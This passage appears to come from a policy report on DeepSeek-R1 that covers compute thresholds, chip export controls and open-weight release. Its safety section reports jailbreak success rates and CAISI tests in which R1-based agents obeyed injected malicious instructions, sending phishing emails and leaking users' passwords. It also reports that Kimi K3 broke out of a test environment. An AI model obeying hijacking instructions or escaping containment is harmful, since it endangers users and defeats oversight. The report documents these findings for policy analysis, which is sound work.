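A threshold of 10^26 FLOP may miss even the leading developer. Heim and Koessler noted that no developer had officially reported a model above it by July 2024. Ord thought that deep research, an OpenAI product based on o3, might outperform a system pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP while technically remaining below the threshold. If so, the US order would have missed OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models, as well as DeepSeek, which caught up with it. This is a stronger objection to the US threshold than R1 is, because the usual defence doesn't apply to it.

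### What lawmakers did afterwards

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, keep the presumption at 10^25 FLOP and the power to designate other models. According to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*, the Commission considers training compute the most suitable measure for now, but accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy and says it may change its approach.

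R1's training compute is far above 10^23 FLOP, the lower threshold at which a model with general uses counts as a general-purpose model, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. Developers of general-purpose models have basic duties, such as adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. Developers of some open-source models don't have to provide technical documentation. The tougher duties, including tests for dangerous abilities, would apply to R1 only if it were designated.

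Pressure to change the threshold has continued. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) warned that it could quickly become a poor proxy for risk. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were about to pass the threshold, and that experts and EU governments had asked for an update but the Commission hadn't committed to one. EU lawmakers amended the Act that July but left the existing duties on general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million. The Commission has these powers over models above the threshold, but it has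 to choose to use them on a model below it.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses a stricter definition, with a threshold of 10^26 training operations and a separate revenue test for the largest developers. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so DeepSeek couldn't leave out V3 by presenting R1 as a small separate project. But even the combined total for V3 and R1 is only about a thirtieth of the threshold. Ord notes that regulators can't switch to a test of ability under SB 53, as they could in the EU, so a model like R1 stays outside the law however capable it is.

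New York's legislature tried to deal with distillation in the RAISE Act. The version it passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, as well as models distilled from those if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

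The June version probably wouldn't have covered R1 either. By DeepSeek's account, it didn't distil R1 from an American model. If OpenAI's accusation that it did were true, and the model it copied was large enough to count, the combined $5.87 million compute bill for V3 and R1 would only just have passed the $5 million threshold. Even then, the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. The small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 were more clearly exempt, because R1 itself was below the threshold for a frontier model.

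## What did DeepSeek-R1 show about export controls on chips?

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, partly to slow Chinese AI. A little over two years later, DeepSeek matched o1 on several tests with a model trained on Nvidia chips. Some commentators concluded within days that the controls had failed, or had even helped DeepSeek by forcing it to economise. Others thought R1 made the controls more important. By its own account, DeepSeek trained on chips that were legal to buy until October 2023, so R1 shows that the first version of the rules had a large gap but is much weaker evidence about the later rules.

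### The rules and the chips

The 2022 rules applied to chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, which is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Both matter for training because developers spread a large model over many chips. According to Gregory Allen's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, officials mistakenly expected Chinese companies to have nothing better than the V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017. They assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a new chip that stayed under one of the limits.

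Nvidia found a much quicker way, using the fuses in its chips that let it switch off faulty parts after manufacture. It blew some of these fuses on its A100 to slow the interconnect, left the processing power unchanged, and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800, a version of the newer H100, needed only minor redesign. Both were so close to the originals that there was almost no market for smuggled A100s and H100s while the A800 and H800 were on sale.

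Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it didn't ban the two chips until October 2023. In the meantime, Nvidia reported more than $9 billion in sales to China, although that figure includes chips that few people use for AI.

Nvidia then sold China the H20, whose computing performance is 6.7 times worse than the H100's, according to RAND. That makes it a poor chip for training on text, but its fast memory makes it good at running a finished model, or inference. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* puts it 20% ahead of the H100 at inference. In December 2024, the US restricted sales of this kind of memory, but not of chips that already contained it.

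SemiAnalysis' estimate of DeepSeek's chips, which Allen breaks down by type, includes chips from every stage of these rules:

| Chip | When Nvidia could legally sell it to China | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Until October 2022 | 10,000 |
| H800 | Until October 2023 | 10,000 |
| H20 | Until 2025 | 30,000 |
| H100 | Never | 10,000 |

If this is right, smugglers supplied about a sixth of the chips. But the breakdown relies on anonymous industry sources, and Heim and Huang's *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* repeats a different report of 50,000 H800s. DeepSeek would have had good reason to hide any H100s, and some Chinese media reported that it trained R1 on them. Nvidia has said that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the controls. The claim that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s is believable because many of V3's engineering tricks are useful mainly when the connections between chips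 are slow.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

On 13 January 2025, a week before R1's release, the US Commerce Department published a much broader set of rules called the AI Diffusion Framework. It required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world and sorted countries into three tiers. According to *Silent Saboteurs*, a February 2025 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, eighteen countries could buy freely, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Countries in the middle tier faced caps and security conditions. American cloud companies had to keep at least half of their computing power in the US and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

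The framework also included the first export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. They covered only the most advanced closed models and exempted open-weight models. A government study had concluded in July 2024 that it was too early to restrict open weights.

The weights rule didn't cover R1 because it was Chinese and because its weights were open. The rule was meant to keep American companies' best closed models out of China, but DeepSeek had made a rough equivalent of one of those models without needing its weights.

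The Trump administration withdrew the AI diffusion framework on 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply with its main requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the withdrawal in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) by saying the framework would have stifled American innovation. Because nobody ever had to comply with those requirements, neither R1 nor anything since can show whether the framework would have worked.

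### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

John Villasenor's *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (Brookings, 2025), published nine days after R1, argued that the controls may be speeding up Chinese AI. He reasoned that a shortage of chips pushes Chinese engineers to use each one efficiently, while American engineers can buy more. Villasenor took DeepSeek's models as a sign that the resulting methods were good enough to compete with the leaders. He also expected China to eventually make its own advanced chips, and then to have both the chips and the methods.

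Other analysts agreed that the shortage had an effect. John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought it had probably prompted some of DeepSeek's innovations. Carter Price and Brien Alkire of RAND wrote that the shortage had pushed Chinese companies to optimise. V3's engineering supports this view, because it works around slow connections between chips, which are the main difference between an H800 and an H100.

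A method that makes up for slow connections between chips mostly recovers performance lost to the export controls. With H100s, DeepSeek could have worked on something else instead of developing it. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design, by contrast, saves computation on any chip, and American companies had good reasons to want that too.

DeepSeek was also an unusual example of a company short of chips. Its parent company, High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, and only four other companies in China had as many. As a trading firm, High-Flyer had been obsessed with fast, efficient computing long before the controls. Heim and Huang suggest that DeepSeek may have needed all those chips to find its efficient methods, because finding such methods takes a lot of trial and error.

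RAND adds that if having less compute led to better innovation, start-ups with few chips would be leading the field. That is a good argument against scarcity being an advantage overall, but it doesn't rule out that scarcity made DeepSeek somewhat more efficient. Testing that would require comparing its methods with those of American companies, which mostly keep theirs secret.

Yasir Atalan took a milder position in CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*. He wrote that export controls "cannot kill innovation" and called for narrower ones with better enforcement. But he still expected the controls to hold China back, because a shortage of chips for inference would stop it from offering its AI services worldwide.

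### Was it too early to judge?

Defenders of the controls replied that R1 tested an outdated version of the rules. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, pointed out that a flaw in the controls, which the government had since corrected, let DeepSeek train on chips very close to the ones OpenAI used. He also thought the controls were meant to deny China enough computing power to use AI throughout its economy and armed forces, and were never likely to stop one company from reaching a particular benchmark score.

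The effect of the later rules should also grow. Chinese companies could keep using the chips they already had, and in January 2025 Nvidia's next-generation Blackwell chips had only just begun to reach American data centres. If the best chip China could buy stayed at its 2023 level while computation per dollar kept doubling every two years elsewhere, Chinese companies would get half as much computation per dollar as American ones by 2025 and a quarter as much by 2027. They could compensate by buying more chips and electricity, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) acknowledges, but the cost would keep rising.

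Efficiency doesn't remove the disadvantage of having fewer chips, since companies with more chips can use DeepSeek's published methods too. Heim and Huang wrote that Americans should be glad DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,000 H800s rather than 200,000 of Nvidia's newest chips.

Allen adds that critics of the controls rarely ask how far China would have got without them. Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so each chip sold to China would have left one fewer for other customers, most likely American ones.

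Defenders of the export controls most like to quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This is fairly strong evidence, because he had nothing obvious to gain by admitting it. Commentators made too much of his remark that Chinese companies needed up to four times as much computing power for the same results. Allen attributes this gap to having to use H800s, but in the version that Heim and Huang quote, half of it comes from using training data less efficiently, which better chips wouldn't fix.

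The defenders' argument also has a weakness, because they could excuse any Chinese success by saying that the controls needed more time or that the US government had only just closed the gap. The government took a year to ban the H800. The press reported its plans to restrict fast memory about six months before it acted, which gave Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, time to stockpile a year's supply. If the government is always late, the controls will work much less well in practice than in theory.

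Amodei made his argument specific enough to test. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans would require millions of chips and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He thought well-enforced controls could stop China from getting that many chips. Smugglers might move tens of thousands, he argued, but he doubted that anyone could hide purchases worth tens of billions of dollars.

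China had other ways to get millions of chips, though. The Institute for Progress reports that Huawei used shell companies to buy over two million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that contain a chip's circuits, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. It estimates that Huawei's stockpiles were enough to make about a million of its best AI chips. China also already had roughly a million H20s, which Nvidia could legally sell there at the time.

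### The assumptions behind US policy

Rhodium Group looked beyond R1 and listed five assumptions on which US policy rested:

- Chip controls will hold back China's own chip production.
- Chinese AI companies will be largely confined to their home market.
- Other countries will come to depend on American chips and cloud services.
- American developers can protect their huge investments from rivals who copy them.
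- Demand for energy will grow exponentially along with AI.

R1 weakened the theory that a shortage of chips would confine Chinese AI to China by keeping Chinese companies from building data centres abroad. Anyone could download R1 and run it on American chips, so DeepSeek didn't need foreign data centres to win foreign users. R1 also made it harder to believe that American developers could protect their investments, because o1's lead had lasted only a few months and DeepSeek charged far less than OpenAI.

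DeepSeek says it trained R1 on Nvidia chips, so R1 can't show whether China could make its own AI chips. That depends largely on SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that produces Huawei's chips with older equipment. Rhodium Group cites a press report that the usable share of Huawei's AI chips had risen from 20% to 40% in a year. Japanese and Dutch companies were still allowed to service SMIC's equipment.

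Rhodium's analysts concluded that R1 hadn't weakened the case for having a lot of computing power. They thought its main effect was to speed up the spread of open reasoning models.

### Free weights still need chips

A country can download R1 for nothing, but it needs chips to run it. How many depends on how long the model reasons. Suppose that 100 million people each make ten requests a day, and that one chip, shared among many users, writes 1,000 tokens a second. These numbers are invented, and a real service would need spare chips for busy hours:

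| Use of the model | Tokens per request | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| Long reasoning | 10,000 | 116,000 |
| A vote among 16 long answers | 160,000 | 1.9 million |

The weights are the same in all three rows. A country with 12,000 chips could offer short answers to everyone or long reasoning to about a tenth of the people. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* likewise argues that the supply of chips would limit both how many AI systems a country could run to do people's jobs and how skilled each one was.

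Even before reasoning models, AI companies typically used 60% to 80% of their computing power to run models, according to Heim and Huang. But they point out that a limit on chips matters much more for some uses than for others. A government that wanted to monitor its whole population would need a huge number of chips, while one that wanted help with a single cyberattack would need very few. Export controls are therefore a poor defence against small, dangerous uses of a model that anyone can download.

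The number of chips a company has also limits how much reinforcement learning it can do, but R1's reasoning stage was too small for this to matter. The 50,000 Hopper chips in SemiAnalysis' estimate could have done its 147,000 chip-hours in about three hours. A rough estimate suggests that xAI spent about $245 million on reinforcement learning for Grok 4. At $2 per chip-hour, a comparable run would occupy the same chips for over three months, during which they couldn't serve users or run other experiments. So a company could have enough chips to make R1 but far too few for later models.

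Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to distinguish chips for training from chips for inference, because much of the training consists of generating answers, which the H20 does well. Six days before R1's release, Kidd predicted that export controls would probably have to adapt to specialised inference chips. The H20 supported his prediction, because the 2023 rules had mostly not restricted it.

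### What DeepSeek and its rivals did next

DeepSeek's app had become the most downloaded free iPhone app in the US by 27 January 2025. The company then suffered widespread outages and stopped accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thinks a chip shortage is a far more likely cause.

He is probably right, but export controls don't necessarily cause a shortage during a sudden rush. OpenAI also had to limit use of a new model, GPT-4.5, because it was short of chips. The controls matter more for what a company can do next, since OpenAI could order Nvidia's best chips and DeepSeek couldn't. DeepSeek still reopened registration, probably after buying or renting more capacity.

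According to Rhodium Group, the pressure also eased because American cloud companies and apps such as Perplexity began to offer DeepSeek's models themselves. Open weights let these rivals serve many foreign users on chips that DeepSeek didn't have to supply. The same approach works for users in China only if Chinese companies can also get enough chips or rent them abroad.

The orders for H20s are better evidence. After R1, the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered about 1.3 million of them for more than $16 billion. The orders were for over six times as many chips as xAI had in Colossus, then the world's largest AI computer, and would have more than doubled China's stock of H20s. If efficient models had made large numbers of chips unnecessary, these companies would have had little reason to spend so much on a chip that Nvidia had deliberately weakened.

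The Institute for Progress argued that the sale was probably illegal anyway, because an existing rule banned exporting such chips for use in Chinese supercomputers. To stay under the rule's limit, the buyers would have had to spread the chips over about 500 separate data centres. The institute suspected that DeepSeek's cluster for training V3 broke the same rule.

### From the H20 to the H200

Shortly afterwards, the US government told Nvidia that exporting H20s did break the supercomputer rule. But it partly relaxed its chip restrictions that December, according to the newsletter AI Central, and by February 2026 its policy was to allow sales of the H200, a stronger chip than any in SemiAnalysis' estimate of DeepSeek's stock. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warned that the policy would give China more advanced chips and be hard to enforce.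 It also called remote access through cloud services a "path of least resistance" for companies that couldn't import chips. A bill in Congress was meant to close that gap. In March, according to the Institute for Progress, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company would restart H200 production for Chinese customers after getting approval from China's regulators. US officials still had to check whether each order would take chips away from American customers. Congress was also considering a Chip Security Act that month, a proposal to build tracking technology into chips.

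### What would settle the argument?

The H20 orders are already strong evidence against the claim that efficiency made the controls irrelevant. The claim that scarcity helped DeepSeek is harder to test. The best test would be to compare how much computing power Chinese and American companies needed to reach the same level of capability at the same time, but the American companies haven't published enough to allow this.

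Those who thought the controls needed time to work expected the gap between American and Chinese models to widen as Blackwell chips spread. Ihle's private benchmarks and CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's V4 Pro give some sign of this, but AISI found that the gap in cyber skills had narrowed. Even if the gap clearly widened, that wouldn't prove that chips were the cause, because American companies also have more money and more customers to learn from. If Chinese companies distil American models, as OpenAI and Anthropic allege, this could also keep the gap small while the shortage of chips got worse.

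A more useful test would measure what a chip shortage directly limits, such as how many people a company can serve, how long its models can reason, and how much reinforcement learning it can run. DeepSeek stopped accepting new users in early 2025, but the halt was brief and a chip shortage is only one possible explanation.

Villasenor's argument depends on China's own chips eventually becoming competitive. In early 2025, Huawei's newest AI chip reportedly had about 60% of the H100's performance at inference. That February, Huawei's founder told Xi Jinping that a network of Chinese companies was aiming for more than 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. The head of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, has said that banning their export would leave China 10 to 15 years behind. The two executives can't both be right about how long the controls will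 hold China back, and it is too early to tell who is closer.

The H200 policy makes this harder to judge, because if Chinese companies keep up from now on, defenders of the controls can blame the decision to sell them better chips.

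## What did commentators conclude about releasing model weights?

Nobody could withdraw R1 once people had downloaded it, and commentators drew very different conclusions from that. Some decided that national limits on publishing weights were now pointless. Others wanted democracies to publish more of their own models, or to prepare for open models in the months before they catch up. Anthropic's Dario Amodei still didn't want anyone to release very powerful models. The US government endorsed open models in July 2025. In October 2026, however, China, whose companies by then published many of the best ones, proposed controls on exporting model weights.

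### Retraining R1

Perplexity's *R1 1776* is a good example of what others can do with published weights. R1 often refused questions on topics that the Chinese government censors, or repeated the government's position. According to eWeek, Perplexity, an American AI search company, felt it couldn't use R1's reasoning until it had fixed this. In early 2025 it trained the model further to answer such questions and published the new weights.

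Perplexity tested R1 1776, its fine-tuned version of R1, on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using human annotators and language models as judges. It reported that it had removed the censorship and that the model still did about as well as R1 at mathematics and reasoning. Hugging Face, the site that hosts the model, lists 285 fine-tuned versions of R1, including R1 1776, and 11 more made from R1 1776. None of them needed DeepSeek's approval under R1's licence.

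Many people outside China would call R1 1776 an improvement, but the same kind of training can also remove a model's refusal to help with a crime.

### How safe was R1 without its filter?

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek's researchers judged R1's safety to be moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and much better with the filter that DeepSeek runs on its online service. They reported that R1 averaged 95.0% on six public safety tests with the filter and 85.9% without it, compared with 93.6% for o1. Higher scores are safer.

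The second average is less informative than it looks because DeepSeek gives a separate score without the filter for only one of the six tests and reuses the earlier scores for the other five. On that one test, R1's score fell from 89.3% to 35.0% without the filter. DeepSeek attributes the low score partly to R1 writing out copyrighted song lyrics when asked.

DeepSeek's in-house test is more useful. The researchers had GPT-4o label each model's answers, then tested the models again with jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's refusals:

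| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, no filter | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, no filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |

The comparison with GPT-4o is fair for plain questions but badly wrong for jailbreaks. The American models' scores include any filters their developers run, which gave those models an advantage. V3 had no such advantage, but R1 was still less safe than V3 in both columns. The two models share a base model, so the difference comes from what DeepSeek did afterwards. DeepSeek also warns that better reasoning makes any dangerous plans R1 provides more workable.

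With the filter, R1 was the safest model in the table against jailbreaks, but it achieved this by rejecting 87.3% of the questions. People who download R1 don't get this filter.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre at NIST, found a similar weakness in 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. It was nonetheless the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In CAISI's simulations, the diverted agents sent phishing emails and gave away users' passwords, so the weakness can also harm users who have no bad intentions.

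These figures don't measure how much R1 could help someone do serious harm. Anthropic examined that risk for biological weapons. Amodei told the podcast ChinaTalk in February 2025 that DeepSeek's model had done worse than basically any other model the company had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing information that is hard to find elsewhere. He added that he didn't think current models were literally dangerous in this way, though they might be within a year or two.

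In September 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave Congress more detail in *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025). He reported that R1-0528 had refused 4 of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons. Two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12, so even they answered about half. He also said that R1 and R1-0528 lacked the capabilities to create materially new national security risks. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and was asking for tighter chip controls, so it had little reason to play down the danger, which makes that assessment more believable.

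A model's refusals matter only if it could otherwise have given real help, and they matter less when the weights are open, because a determined user can train them away. Better refusals would have made R1 safer for ordinary users and stopped some careless criminals. But whether R1 was safe to publish depended mostly on what it could do, and in January 2025 it probably couldn't do much harm.

### Can one country still restrict release?

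American lawmakers had considered restricting open weights before R1 came out. Ball recounts that the ENFORCE Act, which would have let the Commerce Department ban the release of frontier open-weight models, nearly became part of a defence bill in 2024. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework exempted open weights.

R1 gave opponents of a ban on releasing weights the argument that stopping American companies from publishing a model as good as o1 doesn't keep such models away from anyone if a Chinese company publishes one. Ball didn't think governments could control the method either, because reasoning training mostly takes knowledge, and DeepSeek's researchers were good enough to work it out themselves. He thought the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks until models could do something truly dangerous, such as carry out a large cyberattack on their own.

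Others compared AI with nuclear weapons, whose spread governments have limited with some success. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* attributes that success partly to a physical bottleneck, the enriched uranium needed for a bomb. Published weights, by contrast, are a file that anyone can copy. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* takes DeepSeek's models as a sign that methods borrowed from nuclear verification are no longer enough, because nobody can detect misuse or enforce safeguards when people run a model on their own hardware.

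This argument works only for abilities that a foreign developer has already published. If the best American models are ahead, keeping their weights closed still delays everyone else. R1 matched o1-preview after about four months, so an American ban would have delayed the spread of those abilities by roughly that long. The argument also assumes that foreign governments will keep letting their companies publish, which seemed a safe assumption about China in early 2025.

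### Should democracies publish more?

Ball wanted the United States to compete in open-weight models. In January 2025, Meta was the only American company releasing frontier models with open weights, and he noted people in Washington mocked it about as often as they praised it. He thought open models could be a lasting source of influence abroad. They also let outside researchers study how models work, and some regulated industries and government bodies can hardly use closed models because of restrictions on their data.

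The spread of Chinese models supports his point about influence. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to NIST. CAISI found that these models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. R1 1776 shows that an American company can correct this problem without training a model from scratch, but it would have to repeat the correction for each new Chinese model and would still depend on Chinese developers to produce the next one.

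Amodei thought people overestimated the importance of open weights. He told ChinaTalk that a model's strength accounted for 80% to 90% of how much it mattered as a competitor, and that he had seen no evidence of customers preferring a model because its weights were open. He also doubted that open weights help people resist a dictatorship, because a citizen may have a copy on a flash drive but the government still has the biggest data centres. Amodei sells access to closed models, so he has an interest in this view. It is also hard to reconcile with the many companies that hosted R1 within weeks, which they could do only because the weights were public.

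Releasing the weights of more American models doesn't make the Chinese ones less dangerous. Criminals can use either, and Chinese developers can build on both, as DeepSeek did when it distilled R1 into two of Meta's Llama models. So the case for competing is strong while open models are mostly harmless, but weakens as they become more capable.

### Adaptation buffers

In spring 2025, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* for using the delay before open models catch up to prepare. She agreed that advanced AI could help terrorists attack power grids or release new diseases, and that society wasn't ready. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had recently proposed keeping such models from malicious people indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards. But Toner thought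 this would fail and would do a lot of damage to people's freedom.

Her reason is that a model with any given ability costs less to train every year, which also makes fixed compute thresholds less effective. A government that wants to keep people from getting a model with a particular ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, therefore has to watch more and more people. If training costs fall fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost about $100,000 in five years.

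Toner asks readers to imagine that building a nuclear bomb took less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with a few enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

She calls the time between the first warning of a dangerous ability and its spread an adaptation buffer. It has two parts:

length of the buffer = warning before a closed model has the ability + lag until an open model has it

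If tests gave three months' warning, a hypothetical figure, Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months for cyberattack skills would give defenders nine or ten months in all. Toner wants to lengthen the warning through better tests and forecasts, and the lag through short delays before companies publish new abilities. She objects to trying to withhold those abilities forever.

During the buffer, governments and companies could help water and power suppliers improve their security, and build the best AI defences into common software before attackers have equally good tools. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines that work against many viruses, and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these ideas as sketches because she isn't an expert in either field. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already called for more attention to adaptation,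 alongside efforts to limit what models can do.

The plan depends on the buffer being long enough, and Toner admits it may not be. She worries that someone could find a technique that suddenly makes existing models much more capable. Something like this had just happened in mathematics, where R1 doubled V3's AIME score less than a month after V3's release. A safety test of V3 in December 2024 would have given little warning of that jump.

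GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox show how short a buffer can be. Epoch AI reports that the model built them from security fixes that Mozilla had published in its code but hadn't yet sent to users. Defenders therefore had only as long as Mozilla took to ship the update. A software company can adapt within months by shipping fixes faster, but new vaccines and safer power grids take years, so a buffer of under a year is far more useful for browsers than for pandemics.

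Toner thinks that limits on the most advanced models, including chip export controls, may make more sense than adaptation for dealing with AI systems that escape human control. She doesn't claim that adaptation would protect people from such systems.

### Restricting the most powerful models

Amodei thinks open weights are fine up to some level of capability. Above that level, he told ChinaTalk, he wouldn't want China to get a model, whether by stealing it or because someone had released it. He hoped export controls would give the United States a lead of up to two years. With a two-year lead, American companies could take six months to make their models safe and still be ahead.

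A rule for American companies wouldn't bind DeepSeek, so this approach eventually needs China's agreement. Amodei thought an agreement was worth pursuing but didn't expect much. He guessed that treaties might make things 10% safer, and that neither country would stop developing AI without truly compelling evidence that it threatened everyone. He told people who wanted a pause that their first task should be to find this evidence.

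An agreement about terrorists and criminals may be easier to reach, because they threaten both governments. American and Chinese participants in a dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have explored this possibility in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. The two governments would still have to agree on how dangerous a model must be before the limits apply, and on who checks.

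Clark made a more modest proposal, asking Congress to strengthen CAISI so that it could test every frontier model, including foreign ones, preferably before widespread use. CAISI can test a Chinese open model once it is public, but it has no power to delay its release. Testing before then would work only if the developer or the Chinese government wanted it.

Anyone testing a model before release also has to predict what it will be able to do after other people retrain it. A regulator can later reverse a mistaken decision to block a model, but not a mistaken decision to approve open weights. That favours caution in borderline cases, but it is a poor reason to block a model as limited as R1.

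### OpenAI and the US government

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reddit users that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that changing this wasn't its highest priority.

OpenAI released gpt-oss that August, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger of the two has about 120 billion parameters, and both can reason at length. Before the release, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's "High" risk level. This test addresses the retraining problem better than testing refusals does, although OpenAI was judging its own model. OpenAI kept its strongest models closed, so releasing gpt-oss let it compete in open weights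 without risking its lead.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, supported open models for much the same reasons as Ball. It described them as useful to start-ups, researchers and organisations with sensitive data, and strategically important because they could become global standards. It left developers to choose between open and closed release. The plan also directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China, which led to the tests of DeepSeek that September.

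R1 probably hastened these changes, but it wasn't their only cause. Meta had been arguing for open weights for years, and American officials had already decided in 2024 that it was too early to restrict them.

### Do Chinese developers still publish their best models?

Most of the leading Chinese AI companies were still releasing their model weights in the summer of 2026. Since R1, people had speculated that Beijing would force them to stop, but Webster (2026) wrote that August in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that "the open releases have kept coming". OpenAI and Anthropic now faced cheaper models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot that customers could run themselves. In July, Xi Jinping had called for China to encourage open source, but Webster warned against reading too much into this because Xi also asked for "security and controllability" in the same speech.

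Policy analysts were already expecting a change. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that some thought it could be imminent, as models such as GLM-5.2 got closer to the frontier.

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control list. The draft covers the weights and source code of models above certain thresholds. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, lists three, and R1 as it stood in January 2025 would have met only one of them:

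| Threshold in the draft | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP of compute | About 3.5 × 10^24 |
| 2 trillion parameters | 671 billion |
| Among the world's top 10 on relevant rankings | Tied for first on Chatbot Arena |

A ranking test would therefore have covered a model that neither measure of size did. Press accounts differ on how the thresholds work, though. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the parameter and ranking tests apply to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal term for information that could harm national security or the economy if it leaked. Shivam treats such data as a separate ground for control.

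The draft is milder than a ban on open weights. It exempts open-source technology that is already public and promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for other open-source exports. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and APIs. But a company would have to register certain transfers abroad, such as licensing a model to foreigners, even before the rules became final. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no earlier revision of the list that required such registration while still a draft.

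DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the registration within a week, according to a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, quoted in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). So DeepSeek evidently still meant to publish models abroad. Thorbecke concluded in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing was letting the releases continue while making clear that it could stop them.

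The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent malicious groups from attacking critical infrastructure and to keep AI under human control, reasons familiar to many Western advocates of restriction. Strategy probably mattered too. An analyst quoted in Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* thought Beijing increasingly regarded its models' cyber capabilities as a strategic asset.

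By November, companies were changing how they released models. Alibaba announced its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the full weights. This fits Amodei's prediction that companies often stop giving their models away once they need to make a profit, although Alibaba had already kept its Qwen2.5-Max model closed in January 2025. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of their latest models. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights in August, after reviewing the model's security and warning organisations about weaknesses in their systems.

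By then, some misuse had occurred. In October, the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Ding and Anderson also report that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

The companies' formal promises are harder to assess than their actions. DeepSeek was one of 17 Chinese companies that signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had signed an international set at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Neither set is enforceable. Clark told Congress in September 2025 that DeepSeek, unlike the leading American companies, had no published policy requiring it to test its models for dangerous abilities. DeepSeek did publish its safety tests of R1 that month, eight months after it released the weights.

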